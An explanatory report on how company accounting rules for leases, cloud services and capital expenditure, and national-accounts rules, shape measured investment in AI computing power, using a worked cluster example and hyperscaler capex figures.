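# How accounting rules for cloud computing and leases distort measured investment in AI computing power

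## How one group of AI servers is recorded by companies and by statisticians

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train, study and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers with heavy supplies of electricity and cooling. Two kinds of accounts cover spending on AI compute, but neither lists it as a separate item. Companies publish accounts for their shareholders, and government statisticians compile national accounts, the official record of an economy's production, income, spending and investment, from which gross domestic product (GDP) comes.

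Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five American technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had combined capital spending of more than $400 billion in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier, and that projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the data-centre build-out by itself has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment goes to imports. These figures can both be right because the first measures what five companies spend and the second measures how much the build-out has added to the US economy.

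### Who buys from whom

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) divides the AI industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers and AI labs, groups that often overlap. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has them made mostly in Asia by firms such as TSMC in Taiwan. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into racks, and much of that assembly also happens outside the United States.

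A cloud company buys the servers, houses them in its data centres and rents out the computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of this market worldwide. These three, along with Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers because of the scale of their operations. A customer can pay by the hour for each chip at prices posted online, or negotiate a contract that commits it to a minimum yearly spend. Outsiders often cannot see the negotiated prices.

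AI developers, the companies that build the models, are at the end of the chain. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways they use computing capacity. Research often takes the form of many small experimental runs, training is the very large run that produces a finished model, and inference is answering users' requests. Some developers build their own data centres and others rent. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic did not own large data centres and bought their computing from cloud providers. Google does nearly everything itself, helping to design its chips, running the data centres and building the models. Any rent that one part of Google charges another cancels out in its published accounts.

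### One cluster in company accounts

In an invented example, a cloud company buys servers for $10 billion and expects them to last five years. It puts them in a building that cost $4 billion and rents the whole cluster to a single AI developer for $3.5 billion a year. Of that rent, $2.3 billion pays for the servers and $1.2 billion for the building, power and operating staff. The developer uses three fifths of the computing for research, which here includes training new models, and two fifths to serve its customers.

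The proportions are realistic. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, with about two thirds going to IT equipment and the rest to buildings and power supply. At that rate, $14 billion would pay for a campus of roughly 340 megawatts with about 2,000 racks of Nvidia servers.

The rent in the example is less typical. Carpinelli and colleagues found cloud companies quoting between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for a rack that costs about $4.5 million to install, so at list prices an owner with a full data centre recovers its outlay in about a year or less. The developer in the example pays only a quarter of the cluster's cost each year, which is closer to what a lender would want from a reliable borrower. Payments of $2.3 billion a year for five years would repay $10 billion at a little under 5% interest. At list prices the developer would owe more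 than $20 billion for a single year, which is more than the whole cluster cost. The level of rent doesn't change which line each sum is recorded under, but it greatly changes how large the developer looks relative to its landlord.

The cloud company records the $10 billion as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on an asset that will last. It enters the servers on its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes on a given day, and deducts part of their cost from profit in each year of their life, rather than all of it in the year of purchase. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Spread equally over five years, it is $2 billion a year, so the balance sheet shows the servers at $8 billion after one year and at zero after five.

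Without depreciation, the company would charge the full $10 billion to the first year. It would report a loss of $7.7 billion on the servers that year, then a profit of $2.3 billion in each of the next four years because it would have no server cost to deduct from its rent. Its reported profit would change sharply even though the business had not. Depreciation spreads the cost evenly over the five years, so the company reports a steady profit of $0.3 billion a year before operating costs.

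The developer does not own the cluster. If its contract counts as a service and not as a lease, the $3.5 billion is operating expenditure (opex), which a company deducts in full from profit in the period when it uses the service. The developer records about $2.1 billion as a cost of research and $1.4 billion as a cost of serving customers. It reports no servers and no capex on the cluster, even though it is the only user.

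### The same cluster in the national accounts

Statisticians follow a separate rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United Nations' 2025 edition keeps the basic framework of the 2008 one. According to the United Nations' *Introduction* to the new edition, the SNA's procedures are based on those of business bookkeeping, but economic principles take priority where the two conflict.

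GDP is the value of what a country's producers produce, minus their intermediate consumption, which is the goods and services they use up in production. Spending on produced assets that are used in production for more than a year, such as machines and buildings, is gross fixed capital formation, the SNA's term for investment. It counts towards GDP as a final use of what the economy produces or imports.

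Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, give a worked example in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. A software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the program it produces for $100. The licence lasts less than a year, so the $25 is intermediate consumption. The $100 is the customer's investment in software. GDP rises by $100, not $125, because the $100 already includes the AI provider's $25 along with the $75 added by the software firm.

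The rent for computing used to serve customers is treated like that licence. The developer uses up $1.4 billion of computing services to make its products, and whatever value those services have is counted in GDP as part of the products' price. The $2.1 billion of research computing is a harder case, because statisticians treat research as investment while the developer's accountants treat it as an expense.

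The cluster itself clearly counts as investment. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the agency's handbook, requires equipment to have a useful life of more than a year, not to form part of a building, and to be something that a business buying it would normally charge to a capital account. Servers meet all three tests. The building counts as a structure, along with its plumbing, heating and wiring.

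In August 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) drew up a more detailed classification of data centre spending. Servers and storage count as information and communications equipment, standalone racks and back-up generators as other machinery, and the building and its cooling systems as structures. Electricity and water count as intermediate consumption.

Statisticians treat an asset's economic owner, the party that bears its risks and receives its benefits, as the investor. In the example, the cloud company is the economic owner, so it invests $14 billion, with $10 billion in equipment and $4 billion in a structure. If a property company instead owned the building and let it to the cloud company on an ordinary rental, total investment would still be $14 billion. The property company would be the investor for $4 billion of that, which British statisticians would record under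 real estate.

Company accounts also cover a group's operations worldwide, whereas BEA counts buildings and equipment in the United States, regardless of who owns the buildings or where the equipment comes from. If the $10 billion of servers is imported, BEA adds their value to investment and subtracts it as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. BEA also defines assets more broadly than companies do. Some companies record certain software as an expense while others record it as an asset, so BEA treats all software purchases as investment for consistency.

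Companies and statisticians also calculate depreciation differently. The cloud company bases its $2 billion a year on the price it paid for the servers, while statisticians following the SNA use current prices. If equivalent servers became a fifth cheaper, the statisticians' annual charge over the same five-year life would be $1.6 billion.

Suppose that the cloud company buys everything on 1 January and that the rental starts the same day. The first year then looks like this:

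| Whose books | Entry | First-year sum |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Sales to the cloud company | $10bn |
| Cloud company, if it owns the building | Capex | $14bn |
| Cloud company, if it rents the building | Capex | $10bn |
| AI developer | Capex | $0 |
| AI developer | Running costs | $3.5bn |
| National accounts | Investment in equipment and structures | $14bn |

Every entry follows its rules, but the investor and the amount invested differ from one set of books to another. The amount can be $14 billion, $10 billion or zero.

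### Errors of level, timing and attribution

An error in level is a wrong total. The crudest way to make this error is to add the hardware makers' sales, the cloud company's capex and the developer's computing bill, which gives $27.5 billion for a cluster that cost $14 billion. It is just as easy to understate the total, for instance by counting the servers but leaving out the building.

The level of AI investment is also hard to measure in national statistics because AI equipment is in the same categories as all other computers. Highfill and colleagues note that the detailed US product tables have no category for AI alone. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the same problem from three Federal Reserve economists, who have to infer AI's share from broader investment and trade categories. Carpinelli and colleagues add that agencies may be recording some AI servers as intermediate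 inputs, which would make measured investment too low. They do not estimate the size of this effect.

In June, BEA's director promised to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year (Arora 2026). ONS is working on an AI "thematic account", which rearranges the national accounts to highlight a single activity.

Timing errors are harder to spot because every amount may be correct. Under accrual accounting, as BEA (2019) defines it, an asset sale is recorded when ownership passes, and a service sale when the supplier provides the service. If the cloud company took ownership of the example's cluster and opened it on 1 October, it would report the full $14 billion of capex that year, and the developer would report about $0.9 billion of operating costs. The next year, the cloud company's capex on the cluster would fall to zero and the developer's operating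 costs would rise to $3.5 billion, although the same machines were running in both years.

The distortion is greatest in growth rates. If the cloud company adds an identical cluster every January and rents each one to the same developer, its capex stays at $14 billion a year. The developer's annual bill rises from $3.5 billion to $7 billion to $10.5 billion, in step with the number of servers it rents, at least until the oldest wear out. The two differ because capex measures additions to the stock of computing power, while rent follows the stock itself. A forecaster would therefore be badly wrong to infer a flat supply of computing power from flat capex, or doubled investment from a doubled rental bill.

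Construction also creates a smaller timing problem. ONS counts building work as output when the builder does it, but as investment when the owner makes progress payments, so the two series can differ temporarily.

An error of attribution assigns the correct amount of investment to the wrong company. Ranking the companies in the example by capex puts the cloud company first and the developer last, although the developer alone decides what the cluster works on. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the users of data centres are increasingly separate from their owners, as infrastructure funds, property trusts and private equity investors take over ownership. The same kind of financing is starting to be used for the chips.

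Investment figures can also mislead about industry and country. ONS classifies investment by the main business of the unit that reports it, so a data centre can appear under real estate or financial services. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year and said that more than half would be in the United States. Counting the whole sum as American investment could therefore overstate it by nearly $40 billion. When a foreign firm rents Google's servers in an American data centre, Carpinelli and colleagues note, the rent enters the US accounts as an export of computer services. The servers still count as American investment, although a company abroad uses the computing power.

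## When rented computing counts as a lease and when as a service

The developer in the example reported no servers because its contract counted as a service. If the same contract counted as a lease, the developer would record an asset worth billions of dollars and a debt of the same size. US companies determine whether a contract is a lease under ASC 842, the leasing standard that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) issued in 2016. According to BDO's *Lease Accounting (Topic 842)*, a customer puts every lease on its balance sheet but may choose to leave out leases of 12 months or less. A service contract stays off the balance sheet however long it lasts. Ordinary rentals also stayed off before ASC 842, so until then it made little difference whether a contract was a rental or a service.

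### Testing a contract for a lease

Under ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if the customer pays for the right to control an identified piece of property or equipment for a period of time. Accountants first check whether the contract identifies an asset. In Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset*, part of its guide to the standard, a contract for "Server ABC123" identifies its asset explicitly, and a contract for any server of a certain specification does not. The second contract may still identify an asset implicitly. In another Deloitte example, a health-care company's contract requires particular security and encryption. If the supplier has only one server farm that qualifies, the contract implicitly identifies that farm.

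A customer that rents part of something larger has an identified asset only if its part is physically distinct, like one floor of a building, or if it takes substantially all of the capacity. Deloitte reads "substantially all" as 90% or more, so a customer with the right to 93% of a pipeline's capacity has an identified asset, and one with the right to 26% doesn't.

Even a named machine fails the test if the supplier has a real right to swap it for another, meaning that the supplier can make the swap in practice and would gain from it. Under the old standard, the right and the ability were enough, according to Deloitte's *Appendix C — Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840*. A clause that lets a cloud company move its customer to other servers therefore does little to prevent lease accounting if the company would never gain from using it. Replacing a broken server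 doesn't count as a swap. Deloitte's *Shooting for the cloud*, a 2021 guide for companies moving to rented servers, explains that a contract can still contain a lease when the supplier may change servers only for maintenance or upgrades.

The remaining test is whether the customer controls the asset. Deloitte's *3.2 Definition of a Lease* quotes the two conditions: throughout the period of use, the customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits of the asset and the right to direct its use. For a server, directing its use means deciding what it computes and when. ELFA, the trade association of American equipment lessors, gives cloud storage as a difficult case, because the customer may decide what the machine is used for while the supplier operates and maintains it. Under the standard, operating and maintaining a machine does not in itself amount to directing its use,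 so a contract can still be a lease when the supplier staffs the data centre and repairs the hardware.

### Four ways to rent computing

Pay-as-you-go cloud fails the first test for a lease because the customer gets time on whatever machine is free, and the supplier sells the rest of that machine's time to others. CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, bills such customers each month for the hours they used.

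Reserved capacity is usually a service too, though this is more open to dispute. The customer pays for a guaranteed number of chips of a given type, perhaps for several years. The accounting can depend on how the contract defines "capacity", but cloud contracts often use the word without clearly defining it (Morgan Lewis, *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity*, 2026). If the supplier has 100,000 suitable chips spread over a dozen sites, the customer has no identified asset. If the supplier has only one cluster large enough and the customer takes 90% of it, the contract may contain a lease even if it lists no serial numbers, by the same logic as Deloitte's server farm and pipeline examples.

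A named cluster dedicated to one customer is probably a lease if the supplier can't move the customer to other machines or sell the cluster's idle hours, and the customer chooses what work it does. The cluster in the running example nearly meets these conditions. The developer can treat it as a service only if the cloud company has kept some substantial right over the machines.

In colocation, the customer owns the servers and rents space, power and cooling in somebody else's data centre. It records the servers as its own capex, so the only question is whether it leases the space. A locked hall is likely to be a lease because it resembles a floor of a building. Space for racks that the operator may move resembles Deloitte's warehouse example, in which a customer has no lease because it stores 1,000 pallets in a building with room for 10,000 and the owner can move them at any time.

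### Finance leases and operating leases

A customer with a lease then has to classify it. A finance lease is one that meets any of five conditions:

- ownership passes to the customer by the end of the lease;
- the customer has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it;
- the lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life, which companies usually take to mean 75%;
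- the payments, valued at the start of the lease, come to substantially all of the asset's fair value, usually 90%;
- the asset is so specialised that its owner would have no other use for it.

Any other lease is an operating lease. The 90% condition also includes the full amount the customer has guaranteed under a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the shortfall if the asset is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. The debt on the customer's balance sheet includes only what the customer will probably have to pay under that promise. Meta's data-centre leases in Louisiana have such a guarantee.

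The payments have to be discounted because a payment due in five years is worth less than the same payment now. Suppose the developer signs for five years and pays the server part of its rent, $2.3 billion, at the end of each year. At a discount rate of 6%, the first payment is worth 2.3 ÷ 1.06, or about $2.17 billion, and the fifth is worth 2.3 ÷ 1.06⁵, or about $1.72 billion. All five together are worth $9.7 billion, or 97% of the servers' $10 billion price. The contract also covers the servers' full five-year life, so it is a finance lease on both counts. A two-year contract covers 40% of that life and its payments are worth $4.2 billion, or 42% of the price, so it is an operating lease.

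The discount rate is normally the customer's own secured borrowing rate, because the customer seldom knows the rate the owner has built into the rent. A developer with weaker credit uses a higher rate, so it is less likely to meet the value condition on identical terms. At 9%, for example, the five payments are worth $8.9 billion, just under the 90% line.

The assumed life of the servers matters more. A four-year contract covers 80% of a five-year life and is a finance lease. If the servers last six years, it covers only 67% and becomes an operating lease, since its payments are worth only about 80% of the servers' price. Honest accountants could easily differ by a year or two in estimating that life. In 2023 CoreWeave raised the assumed life of its own computing equipment from five years to six. Uniqus' *Building the AI Backbone* distinguishes how long a chip works from how long it earns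 an acceptable return, and notes that a new generation of GPUs arrives every 18 to 24 months.

Deloitte's cloud guide has a similar case, in which a three-year contract is a finance lease if the servers last four years and an operating lease if they last five. But the example is flawed. Deloitte values the servers at $825,000 and $880,000, while the customer pays $790,000 a year, so the payments would meet the value condition for a finance lease in both cases.

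The table shows the developer's accounts under each arrangement, with outright purchase for comparison. It leaves out the $1.2 billion a year for the building, power and staff, and any interest on money borrowed to buy the servers.

| Developer's accounts | Buys the servers | Five-year finance lease | Two-year operating lease | Service contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset at the start | $10bn | $9.7bn | $4.2bn | $0 |
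| Capex in the cash flow statement | $10bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| First-year charge against profit | $2.0bn | $2.5bn | $2.3bn | $2.3bn |
| First-year payment out of operating cash flow | $0 | $0.6bn | $2.3bn | $2.3bn |
| First-year payment shown as repaying debt | $0 | $1.7bn | $0 | $0 |

The finance lease appears on the balance sheet almost as a purchase would, but the cash flow statement shows no purchase because the developer never pays a lump sum for the servers. Companies disclose newly leased assets separately, as a non-cash item, though some, including Microsoft, add finance leases to the capex figure they give investors. The first-year charge is higher than the rent because the developer deducts an equal share of the asset's cost each year ($1.9 billion) plus interest on what it still owes ($0.6 billion). The interest falls as the developer repays the debt, which reduces the charge to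 about $2.1 billion by the fifth year.

The operating lease has a smaller asset only because its term is shorter. The asset for a five-year operating lease on the same terms would also start at $9.7 billion.

The developer could make these assets even larger by treating the fixed fees for services as part of the lease, which the rules allow and CoreWeave does for the property it rents. If the whole $3.5 billion a year were fixed, this choice would bring the developer's five-year asset to about $14.7 billion.

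A finance lease also affects the cloud company's balance sheet, where a claim on the developer's payments would usually replace the servers.

### The international rule

Listed companies in the European Union and many other countries follow IFRS 16, which defines a lease much as the American standard does. *Leases to Be Recognized on Lessee Balance Sheets* explains that the American and international boards did not fully align their rules, and the customer's accounting still differs after a lease begins. IFRS 16 gives customers a single model, close to the American finance lease, with exemptions for short leases and low-value items.

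Under IFRS 16, the two-year lease would start with the same $4.2 billion asset. But in the first year the developer would charge $2.1 billion of depreciation and $0.25 billion of interest instead of $2.3 billion of rent, and about $2 billion of its payment would count as repaying debt. Two developers with identical two-year leases, one reporting under US rules and one under IFRS, could therefore report operating cash flows about $2 billion apart. Neither would report any capex on the servers. A contract that is a service under one set of rules will normally be a service under the other, so IFRS 16 does not bring cloud computing that counts as a service onto the user's books.

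### How companies apply the test

PayPal and Block, two American payments companies, depend on data centres that other firms run. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) reports that PayPal includes data centres among its leases, while Block records the cost of similar third-party facilities as a product development expense. The contracts may differ enough to justify both treatments, but an investor comparing the two balance sheets can't easily tell.

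As a tenant, CoreWeave treats some of its colocation agreements as leases and expenses others. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, its operating-lease assets grew from $2.6 billion to $8.2 billion during the year. New operating leases added $5.8 billion of assets, which are not included in the $10.3 billion of cash the company spent on property and equipment.

CoreWeave generally treats its customer contracts as services because it judges that they involve no identified asset or that customers do not control the hardware. Its auditor, Deloitte & Touche, listed this judgement as a critical audit matter, meaning one that was especially challenging to audit. CoreWeave has $5.1 billion of revenue, 67% of it from a single customer. If that customer's contracts were leases, billions of dollars of equipment could appear on the customer's balance sheet. Lockwood, who publishes notes on AI computing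 companies, describes CoreWeave's reserved clusters as exclusive access to a subset of the GPUs, perhaps 95% of them in a given month, on machines that customers use without a layer of virtual servers in between. For clusters like these, it is more plausible that CoreWeave can change which machines it supplies than that the customer doesn't direct their use.

Some customers hold both leases and service contracts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments, a category that usually includes long cloud contracts, and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The filing's measures overlap, so the two figures can't simply be added. Anthropic previously bought computing as a service, but it has also begun to lease chips directly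 and have others run them in dedicated buildings. As this arrangement spreads, Anthropic's reported assets will grow faster than its use of computing.

### Subscriptions to AI software

Businesses that pay an AI developer for access to its models apply a separate test, in ASC 350-40, the US standard on software that a company uses internally. According to Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a hosting contract includes a software licence only if the customer has the right to take possession of the software at any time without a significant penalty, and could feasibly run it on its own machines or a third party's.

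Most AI subscriptions meet neither condition, since the developer keeps the model and few customers could run it. The customer therefore records the fee as an expense. It can record some setup costs, such as the cost of connecting the system to the company's databases, as an asset and charge them to operating expense over the life of the subscription. If a company sells a product that calls a model, the fees for those calls are a cost of that product.

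The outcome changes when a company downloads an open model and adapts it on rented GPUs, because it then possesses software. According to Crowe, the company can put the GPU bill for a production run on its balance sheet as part of the software's cost if it had already settled on the method, but not the bill for earlier experiments. If the company hasn't tracked which GPU hours served which purpose, Crowe considers it appropriate to expense them all. The recorded cost of a software asset can therefore include rented computing, even though the rental itself was a service.

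FASB has rewritten this standard for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027. Companies will not be able to record the cost of a new kind of software as an asset until they have resolved any significant uncertainty about it. According to Crowe, FASB observed that the period in which the cost of novel or unproven software qualifies as an asset might be short, which would push more GPU spending into expenses.

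### Whether rented computing should be the user's asset

CoreWeave's committed customers pay whether or not they use the machines, and some sign for six years, the full period over which CoreWeave depreciates its equipment. A six-year customer bears the risk that the chips sit idle and gets nearly all the computing they do. An owner seems to get nothing more except the scrap value. In the running example, the developer promises payments worth 97% of the servers' price whether the contract is a lease or a service.

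Lenders already look past the chips' legal owner to the company that uses them. Epoch AI describes a vehicle that owns Google-designed chips for Anthropic and services its debt from Anthropic's lease payments. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts that debt at about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic's contract is a lease, but a long service contract that the customer must pay regardless of use can support borrowing in much the same way.

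Companies can also choose the contract wording that determines the accounting treatment. In an example from Deloitte's cloud guide, a customer can get effectively the same computing through a service contract, a finance lease or an operating lease, and Deloitte presents the choice as a way to reach the accounting result the customer wants. Executives' pay is often tied to earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, which excludes the cost of a finance lease but includes the cost of a service.

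Defenders of the current distinction between leases and services can reply that a cloud customer buys much more than machines. CoreWeave maintains the hardware and guarantees a level of availability, and a third of the rent in the running example, $1.2 billion, pays for the building, power and staff. That is a good reason to leave the $1.2 billion out of the developer's asset, but it doesn't settle how to treat the other $2.3 billion, because ASC 842 already lets customers separate a lease from the services sold with it.

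The supplier's right to substitute other chips is a better reason to treat rented computing as a service. FASB considered a wider definition of a lease that could have covered contracts specifying only the type of asset, but rejected it because a customer who can't identify the asset usually can't control it. That reasoning is surely right for a company that rents a few hundred GPUs from a large cloud, because the supplier can move the work overnight and the customer may never notice. It is much less convincing for a training run on tens of thousands of chips wired together in one building, where the supplier may have nowhere else to run it.

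Many contracts are also shorter than they look. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, agreed in May 2026 to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). But either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion. Under ASC 842, a lease that both sides can end without a significant penalty counts as lasting only for the notice period. Even if these agreements identified particular machines, Anthropic could probably treat them as short-term leases and keep them off its balance sheet.

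The owner also keeps most of the risk when contracts are short. If the developer in the example signs for two years, the cloud company has recovered only $4.2 billion of its $10 billion, in present value, when the contract ends. It must earn the rest by renting out servers that are at least one generation old by then. Lockwood notes that CoreWeave moves its older GPUs to inference when a contract ends, so later customers pay for the rest of the GPUs' life.

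## What companies' capital expenditure figures include

The line between finance and operating leases also affects hyperscalers' capex, the figure that forecasters watch most closely. Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion for the quarter to September 2026, after forecasting more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. In the same quarter, Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment and took on $7.4 billion of finance leases, according to *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the company's earnings call. Either $45.2 billion or $39.4 billion could fairly be called its capex.

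### Three definitions

The narrowest definition counts the cash a company pays for property and equipment during the period. All five hyperscalers must report this amount in their cash flow statements. Alphabet and Oracle use it as their headline capex, and Amazon does too after subtracting what it receives from property sales and incentives. Meta adds the principal it repays on finance leases, which is the part of each payment that reduces the debt. Microsoft adds the whole value of a finance lease when the lease begins. None of the five counts operating leases.

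Suppose that the cloud company in the running example still buys $10 billion of servers, but rents the $4 billion building for 15 years at $350 million a year. At a 6% discount rate, the rent is worth $3.4 billion, or 85% of the building's price. In the first year, about $0.2 billion of the rent is interest and $0.15 billion is principal. First-year capex would be:

| How the company gets the building | Cash paid (Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle) | Cash plus principal repaid (Meta) | Including new finance leases (Microsoft) |
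|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $14bn | $14bn | $14bn |
| Finance lease | $10bn | $10.1bn | $13.4bn |
| Operating lease | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |

The company has the same servers in the same building in every row. Under a finance lease, Meta's definition counts the whole $3.4 billion, but over 15 years.

### Microsoft's growth rates

In the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft's headline capex was $34.9 billion, according to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). OpenCapital's *Microsoft MSFT Q1 2026 earnings* lists its cash capex as only $19.4 billion. Over the following year, the headline figure grew by 30% and the cash figure by 103%.

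Most of the difference comes from the earlier quarter, when Microsoft took on $11.1 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites, and seems to have received several billion dollars of equipment that it had not yet paid for. A year later the leases were smaller. Cash payments and new leases together came to $46.8 billion, more than the headline figure, probably because Microsoft was paying for equipment delivered earlier.

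The quarter to June 2026 shows a similar gap. Headline capex rose 71% to $41 billion, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion* reports. Cash capex rose by about 110%, from $17.1 billion to $35.8 billion. (Those two quarterly sums come from subtracting the nine-month totals in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3* from the full-year totals in the annual report that Microsoft (2026) published in July.)

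Both growth rates include buildings, so neither is ideal for forecasting AI compute. Microsoft also discloses roughly what share of its headline capex goes to short-lived assets, mainly graphics chips and ordinary processors. The share was about half in the September 2025 quarter and about three quarters a year later, or roughly $17 billion and $34 billion. Spending on these assets therefore nearly doubled, while headline capex rose by less than a third. Higher memory and storage prices explain some of the increase, so the number of machines grew more slowly than the spending on them.

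When a company publishes only cash capex, an outsider can use its balance sheet to estimate the value of the property and equipment it added. Microsoft's property and equipment, after depreciation, rose from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year to June 2026. Its charge for depreciation, amortisation and other items was $38.5 billion, of which about $4 billion appears to relate to intangible assets such as patents and customer lists. Adding the remaining $34.5 billion or so to the $108 billion increase suggests that Microsoft added a little over $140 billion of property and equipment, compared with cash capex of $115.9 billion. The difference is mostly leased property and equipment still to be paid for. The method is rough because it ignores assets that the company sold or wrote off.

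### How a longer building life cut reported capex

On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it would assume from that month that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. The change has little effect on profit in the current fiscal year but a large effect on capex, which includes finance leases but not operating leases. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's life, so a lease on one of these buildings must now run for 18¾ years to qualify, up from 11¼. Microsoft's finance leases had 13 years left on average in June 2025, so many new leases on similar terms will now be operating leases.

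The lease on the building in the example would also change category, from finance to operating, if the building's assumed life were 25 years instead of 15. The 15-year lease would then cover only 60% of the building's life, and the present value of the rent is less than 90% of the building's price. If no other condition for a finance lease applied, the cloud company's capex under Microsoft's definition would be $10 billion instead of $13.4 billion.

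Microsoft said that its investment plans for calendar 2026 had not otherwise changed, but it now expected capex of about $175 billion. A Morningstar analyst quoted by CFO Dive put the earlier forecast at $190 billion. The forecast therefore fell by about $15 billion, or 8%, without the company cancelling anything. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reported that the new forecast was below Wall Street's estimates. An analyst who compared the two forecasts without reading about the leases would have concluded that Microsoft was slowing its investment.

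In October the forecast fell again, to about $170 billion, at least partly because of physical delays. AlphaSense reports that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and that Microsoft expected its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 as the capacity arrived. Unlike the July cut, which gave no information about the supply of computing power, the October cut suggests a delay of some months.

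Cash capex excludes new leases, so this kind of reclassification does not affect it. But that means it misses leased data centres, so it is no better a measure of how much a company is expanding.

### The five companies on one definition

The cash figure is the only one that all five companies publish in the same form. The next table covers calendar 2025, except for Oracle, whose figures are for the 12 months to November because of its financial year.

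| Company | Headline capex, 2025 | Cash paid for property and equipment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | $132bn |
| Microsoft | $118bn | $83bn |
| Alphabet | $91bn | $91bn |
| Meta | $72bn | $70bn |
| Oracle | $36bn | $36bn |
| Total | $445bn | $412bn |

Microsoft ranked second by headline capex, not far behind Amazon, but third on a cash basis, behind Alphabet. The total for the five companies changes by only 8%, so the choice of definition matters much less for the industry as a whole than for comparing two companies. The cash total also agrees with Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for the same five.

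Microsoft's larger headline figure is justified because it includes leased buildings that the company could use, which the cash figures leave out. A fairer ranking would add every company's new finance and operating leases to its purchases. The companies disclose newly leased assets in the notes to their accounts, but few published comparisons of capital expenditure include them.

Companies' forecasts also use different definitions. In February 2026 Amazon said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year. By July, according to FactSet (2026), a financial data company, Alphabet's forecast was $180 billion to $190 billion and Meta's was $125 billion to $145 billion. Meta's range includes principal repaid on finance leases, while Microsoft's forecast includes the full value of new finance leases.

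FactSet put the five companies' combined capex at more than $690 billion for their 2026 financial years and close to $800 billion for calendar 2026. The first figure is cash spending, while the second includes finance leases and customers' advance payments. They also cover different months, since Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Microsoft may account for about two thirds of the $110 billion gap, because it paid $116 billion in cash in its 2026 financial year and still forecast $190 billion for the calendar year when FactSet published.

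Guidance for 2027 mostly gives the direction of spending rather than amounts. Alphabet has said its capex will rise further, and Microsoft expects its own to grow in the year to June 2027. FactSet reports that analysts expect the five companies to spend more than $900 billion in their 2028 financial years. They expect growth to be fastest in 2026, at over 80%, though they have repeatedly raised their estimates.

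### Free cash flow

Investors use free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, to judge whether a company can fund its expansion from its own business. US accounting rules do not define free cash flow, so companies choose which capital expenditure to subtract.

Microsoft reports its headline capex beside its free cash flow, but it calculates free cash flow by subtracting only cash capex from operating cash flow. In the September 2026 quarter, it subtracted $39.4 billion from $58 billion, leaving free cash flow of $18.6 billion. Subtracting the headline capex of $45.2 billion would have left $12.8 billion, almost a third less.

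Meta calculates free cash flow by subtracting both cash purchases of property and equipment and principal repaid on finance leases from operating cash flow. Its 2025 free cash flow was about $44 billion, and it would have been about $46 billion by the method that Alphabet and Oracle use, which subtracts only the purchases. Amazon adds back incentives and the proceeds of property sales, which accounted for more than $3 billion of the $11 billion of free cash flow it reported for 2025.

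Meta's method treats the two kinds of lease most consistently. In the running example, it subtracts the full $350 million of first-year rent on the building from free cash flow under either kind. The other four companies' method would subtract the full rent under an operating lease, but only the $0.2 billion of interest under a finance lease, because it counts repayments of principal as financing. Buying the building would reduce free cash flow by $4 billion at once under every method.

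Microsoft's change to the useful lives of its buildings will therefore reduce its reported capex and slightly reduce its reported free cash flow. If the $15 billion of leases had the same terms as the example, annual free cash flow would at first be about $0.6 billion lower than under the old treatment, although Microsoft would pay the same rent.

FactSet expected free cash flow for the 2026 financial year to be close to zero or negative at Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and noted that Microsoft relies more on finance leases than they do. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide, with some of Microsoft's rivals turning more to capital markets. The divide is real, since Microsoft's free cash flow would still be comfortably positive after subtracting its headline capex, but Microsoft's accounting makes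 its lead look larger than it is.

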